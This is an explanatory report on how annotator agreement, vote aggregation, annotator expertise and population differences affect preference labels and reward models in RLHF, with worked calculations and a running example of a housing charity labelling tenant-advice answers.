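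Questions of value are harder, because there may be no single right label. When Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant features such as text format. They gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs, so their success is weaker evidence about contested questions. An AI judge following one set of principles can label such questions very consistently, but only by applying one answer to everyone. *Who Should We Listen to More?* instead tests using a limited number of human labels for selected comparisons and AI labels for the rest. It measures success by the welfare of personas with different preferences, which can reveal a group that the AI labels serve badly.

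### People get hard pairs wrong too

These objections would be stronger if human labels were reliable on difficult tasks. Liu and colleagues had the same people label pairs of responses in three ways, and measured how much the labels improved a reward model with an average score of 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had a language model's notes on what a good answer should contain, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Each condition used a different set of pairs, and the sets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the unaided labels may not have helped at all.

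The researchers also found language models more reliable than the human annotators on mathematics and programming, where few annotators were experts. In the relabelling test, the guided language models agreed with the original labels on objective questions more often than people without AI tools did. That test somewhat favours AI, because the original labellers had used AI tools.

The RLTHF results also suggest this. Training on the original human chat labels gave a win rate of only 51.0%, and using a reward model to override a quarter of them raised it to 55.7%. A method that beats "full human annotation" on such data may only be doing better than labels from tired crowdworkers.

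For hard tasks, it is most useful for a team to compare AI labels with those of people who can look things up, run code and question a model's reasoning. Such labelling takes longer, up to five minutes a pair in Liu and colleagues' project. *The Differential Reasoning Router* describes a statistical test by Calderon and colleagues (2025) for whether a model can replace the annotators, which needs only a limited number of human labels. If the charity ran such a test with a housing lawyer's labels, it could find out whether the judge gets the deadlines right before paying for 20,000 labels.

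## How much do the annotators change the result?

A housing lawyer and a crowdworker could label the same 20,000 pairs of responses noticeably differently. In most published preference data, two people judging the same pair agree 60% to 80% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, which more labels can average out, but much of it comes from people wanting different things. Changing the annotators can also change which model comes out ahead, at least when the models are close. Almost no one has tested whether it changes which training method needs fewer labels.

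### Agreement rates

When Ziegler and colleagues answered the same questions about sentiment and summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. These rates look very low, but every question offered four responses, so people guessing at random would agree only 25% of the time. One way to correct for guessing is

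corrected agreement = (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance)

For 60% agreement with four options, this gives 0.35/0.75, or 0.47. With two options, where chance agreement is 50%, agreement has to reach about 73% to give the same result.

Later projects reported almost exactly that. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives a rate of 72% for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues found about 73% among the annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data. Annotators therefore didn't become more consistent between 2019 and 2020, even though the raw rate rose by 12 points. The highest recent figure here is nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs, reported by *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data.

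| Task | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment and summaries, 2019 | Researchers with each other | 4 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Sentiment, 2019 | Researchers with hired annotators | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Summaries, 2019 | Researchers with hired annotators | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Summaries, 2020 | Annotators with each other | 2 | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Hired annotators with each other | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
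| Anthropic's chat data, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |
| Responses from two models, 2025 | Annotators with each other | 2 | Nearly 80% | 0.6 |

Agreement also depends on which pairs people compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, according to Gooding and Mansoor, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. This is an easily overlooked drawback of labelling a policy's current outputs, because two responses from one policy tend to be harder to tell apart.

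Ties make rates even harder to compare. MultiPref is a dataset of 10,461 pairs, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field. About 26% of the labels are ties. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) counted how often the experts and the crowdworkers favoured opposite responses. For the same labels, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the rule for settling ties and split votes.

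Filtering can raise measured agreement even when annotators are no more careful. Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, but they calculated it after discarding outlying judgements and the most disputed pairs. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. For an earlier dataset in the series, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.706 for helpfulness ratings after similar filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a kappa of 0.389 for the preferences implied by that dataset's unfiltered judgements. They found 0.268 for MultiPref, which had no such filtering.

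A kappa of 0.27 can correspond to much more than 27% agreement. In *WorldJen* (2026), a test of video generators, annotators agreed on 66.9% of pairs, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.273.

### More pairs or more votes?

Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response with probability q. If q is 75%, three annotators are all right 42% of the time and exactly two are right another 42%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. Collecting three votes on every pair therefore makes the labels more accurate, but the same number of votes could have covered three times as many pairs.

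The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of their signal, which is 2q − 1 for an annotator with accuracy q. One label is therefore worth (2q − 1)², which is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses at random. At 75% accuracy, a label is worth 0.25, so three labels on separate pairs are worth 0.75 in total. If all three labels are for the same pair, their majority vote is 84% accurate and is worth (2 × 0.84 − 1)², or 0.47.

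| Accuracy of one annotator | One label on each of three pairs | Majority of three on one pair |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 1.92 | 0.89 |

Separate pairs are better at every level of annotator accuracy, and by the widest margin when annotators are most accurate. A team can estimate the worth of its labels without knowing the right answers, because under these assumptions (2q − 1)² equals twice the agreement rate minus one. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate gives 0.26, so the middle row of the table is realistic. By the same formula, labels on Stiennon and colleagues' hardest pairs were worth 0.3 each and those on the easiest 0.6, although a model may learn things from hard pairs that it can't learn from easy ones.

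The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, that all pairs are equally hard and informative, and that a new pair costs nothing beyond the label. It also reduces three votes to one label, which discards the difference between a unanimous vote and a split one.

That last loss may be considerable. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate 1,761 responses, with about three people rating each one. They then used DPO to make seven models less toxic, combining the toxicity ratings in five ways:

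| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | 0.242 |
| Average of the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Taking the majority vote of three ratings worked hardly better than using one person's rating. Keeping every rating worked much better. This also tripled the number of training examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, since averaging the ratings did nearly as well with one example per response. Requiring unanimity worked worst, probably because the annotators disagreed about some 85% of the responses, which would have left only about 260 to train on.

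### When repeated votes are worth paying for

Repeated votes make sense when new pairs are expensive. At 75% accuracy, three votes per pair are a better use of money than single votes if obtaining a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it once. If the housing charity's staff take three minutes to write a realistic question from a tenant and two minutes to judge a pair of answers, the ratio is 1.5, so three votes are better. Single votes are better if the charity already has thousands of questions on file.

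The choice is less clear for test sets. A perfect reward model would score only 75% against single labels that are right 75% of the time, and 84% against majority votes. Measuring a reward model's accuracy therefore requires repeated votes. But labelling errors shrink every model's lead over guessing by the same proportion, so single labels on more items can still work well for finding out which of two models is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that, with a fixed budget, rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

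*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests the opposite. When its statistical model accounted for each rater's behavior across items, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of conversations rated for safety. This is probably because strict raters are strict about everything, so averaging out their strictness requires more raters rather than more items judged by the same few people.

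Screening annotators also requires some overlap in the pairs they label, since a person who never labels the same pair as anyone else is hard to check. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that alternates between inferring the likely right answer to each pair, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and recalculating each annotator's reliability from how often they chose that answer. The overlap can be small. Ziegler and colleagues repeated only 5% of their questions.

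This kind of screening can't distinguish a careless annotator from a careful one with unusual tastes. Both disagree with the majority.

### When disagreement isn't error

Gooding and Mansoor tested how agreement between annotators affects training, using the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 comparisons: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a deliberate mixture and one chosen at random. The mixture gave the highest accuracy on new comparisons, and the low-agreement set gave by far the lowest. This suggests that disagreement is not only carelessness, because if it were, the high-agreement set should have worked best.

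They also measured how closely the reward models' rankings of news summaries matched experts' ratings. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

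Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a range of agreement is better than maximum agreement. They argue that people agree when one summary is obviously worse, and that a reward model trained only on such pairs learns superficial signs of quality. The results fit this explanation fairly well, but random selection has the highest average correlation of the four. It also doesn't require paying several people to measure agreement. The researchers trained only one reward model per set, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

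The poor result for the low-agreement set isn't surprising. In one comparison that is likely in that set, 11 people preferred one summary of a post about a road trip and 11 preferred the other, so either training label would be arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues studied why annotators disagree. They called a pair contested if annotators chose different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Three of the researchers then examined 50 contested pairs from each dataset. Length was a cause of disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, format in 20% and 32%, and vague prompts in about a fifth of each. Mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may catch and another miss, were a cause in only 14% and 24%. The samples are small and a disagreement can have several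 causes, but more careful annotators would evidently still disagree about many pairs.

Reward models barely reflect disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the difference in predicted reward between the two responses in new pairs. The average difference was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most considered the pair a tie, and 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. A policy trained on this reward model would get almost as much reward for taking a side in a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers. Training on each annotator's label separately didn't solve the problem. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at identifying contested pairs.

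What counts as an error depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three: extending the designers' own judgement to more cases, providing evidence about some fact, and deciding, as representatives of the public, how a model should behave. An annotator who disagrees with the lawyer about whether an answer gives tenants the right deadline is probably wrong. But if the charity wants to know how long an answer tenants like to read, a split vote is a finding rather than an error, and testing annotators against the designers' own answers would remove people whose views the charity needs.

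Wang and colleagues gave the HelpSteer3 annotators detailed guidelines. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset from 3,603 people in five countries who were instead told to rely solely on their own opinion. Low agreement between annotators would be a defect in HelpSteer3, but in the other dataset it would be a finding about how much people's preferences differ.

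### Experts and crowdworkers

MultiPref allows a direct comparison of experts with crowdworkers because both groups labelled every pair. Jha avoided the problem of ties by using only the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite responses on 9.2% of these pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts chose opposite responses in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

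Jha attributes these reversals to whom a project hires, but chance could produce many of them. If both groups had identical preferences and each person chose the better response 82% of the time, two pairs of people would still contradict each other on about 9% of the items where both pairs were unanimous, ignoring ties. Jha doesn't report a comparison of crowdworkers with other crowdworkers, which would show how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise.

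The models' win rates are better evidence that experts and crowdworkers differ. Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each of the six models appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone should change a win rate by only about 1 point. The two groups' tastes therefore probably differ, though not by much.

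The company that supplies the annotators can matter, as well as their qualifications. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while those from Translated more often rated the two responses as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train people to give stronger judgements, but Translated's annotators also had different prompts, which may have been easier. A method that uses the strength of preferences could perform differently with each supplier's labels.

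### Different populations

The largest recent study of who prefers which model, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), comes from the recruitment company Prolific. In it, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talked to two anonymous models at once and chose between them. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons over 54.

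Some of this movement is noise. Each group supplied only about 130 to 190 comparisons per model, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the age groups had at least as much data as the others, so the larger shifts by age are probably real.

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on different groups' ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar (0.046). Replacing separate ratings with a majority vote had worsened results by 0.084, so in this experiment how the ratings were combined mattered more than who gave them.

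These gaps don't show that one group gives better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models. A group that rates emotional awareness much as GPT-4o-mini does will appear to have trained the better model. Conservative and Black participants did rate the original responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. All the prompts also concerned gender, and groups may differ more on that than on a topic such as tenants' deposits.

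Collecting more labels from people with minority views may not be enough to serve them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested algorithms that predict each annotator's opinions separately. The algorithms worked better for annotators who agreed with others, and the number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that the algorithms need to change as well as the data.

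### Ordinary users and annotators with AI tools

A chatbot's users know what they wanted when they asked a question, and they label for free. They also have no reason to be careful. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to detect careless users by showing each of them responses from two different models, one of which is known to be better. The chance that a user picks the better model's response is

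1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive person would pick the better model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the better model about 37 times in 50, and a user with an η of 0.2 about 27 times. Chance moves these counts by only three or four, so 50 labels are usually enough to tell the two users apart.

Cai and Li dropped the least attentive fifth of users and trained a model with DPO on the remaining labels. Its win rate against the starting model rose by 1 to 6 points in their four main tests, despite the smaller dataset. When both responses came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering had no effect. This limits the method's use in online collection, where both responses normally come from the current policy.

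The experiment simulated its users, using a reward model to generate attentive choices and random numbers to generate careless ones, so none of them had a good reason to prefer the weaker model. A real user who likes short answers might have one, and the method would classify that person as inattentive.

Annotators who secretly use AI tools would cause the opposite problem by looking too reliable. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. If three crowdworkers paste the same pair into the same chatbot, their votes will probably match, and the majority vote will be no more accurate than the chatbot. There seems to be little evidence on how often annotators break rules against AI tools, or on whether this has affected any published comparison of methods.

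### Does the better method stay better?

Very few experiments address this directly. Ouyang and colleagues had a separate group of annotators, who had supplied no training labels, compare InstructGPT with GPT-3. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original annotators did. That is reassuring, but the new annotators came from the same suppliers, and the gap between the models was large.

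Jha's six MultiPref models ranked in the same order whether experts or crowdworkers judged them, and so did the six on MT-Bench. This was partly luck, because two of the MultiPref models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha estimates that changing the annotators would alter the order of at least one pair in 28% of rankings of six models and 86% of rankings of ten.

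Both results concern finished models. To test whether a training method's advantage depends on the annotators, researchers would have to train the competing methods separately on each group's labels. Ali and colleagues had suitable data, but they compared DPO with GRPO only on everyone's ratings combined. No published experiment appears to repeat a comparison of feedback efficiency with two groups of people. The closest experiments compare people with simulated annotators. In one of these, Yuan and colleagues saw the better reward-model design change with the source of the labels.

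Jha's figures suggest that any two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places when the annotators change. SimPO's 2.5-point lead over DPO in the comparison of eight losses is well below that threshold, so it could reverse with different annotators. PPO's 17-point lead over simple finetuning in AlpacaFarm is far above it.

Label-savings ratios are more sensitive to the choice of annotators than rankings are. In Jha's data, changing the annotators typically moved the gap between two models by 2.6 points. If a method gains 1 point each time its labels double, a 2.6-point shift multiplies or divides the measured ratio by about 6. A tenfold saving measured with crowdworkers could then be less than twofold or about sixtyfold with experts.
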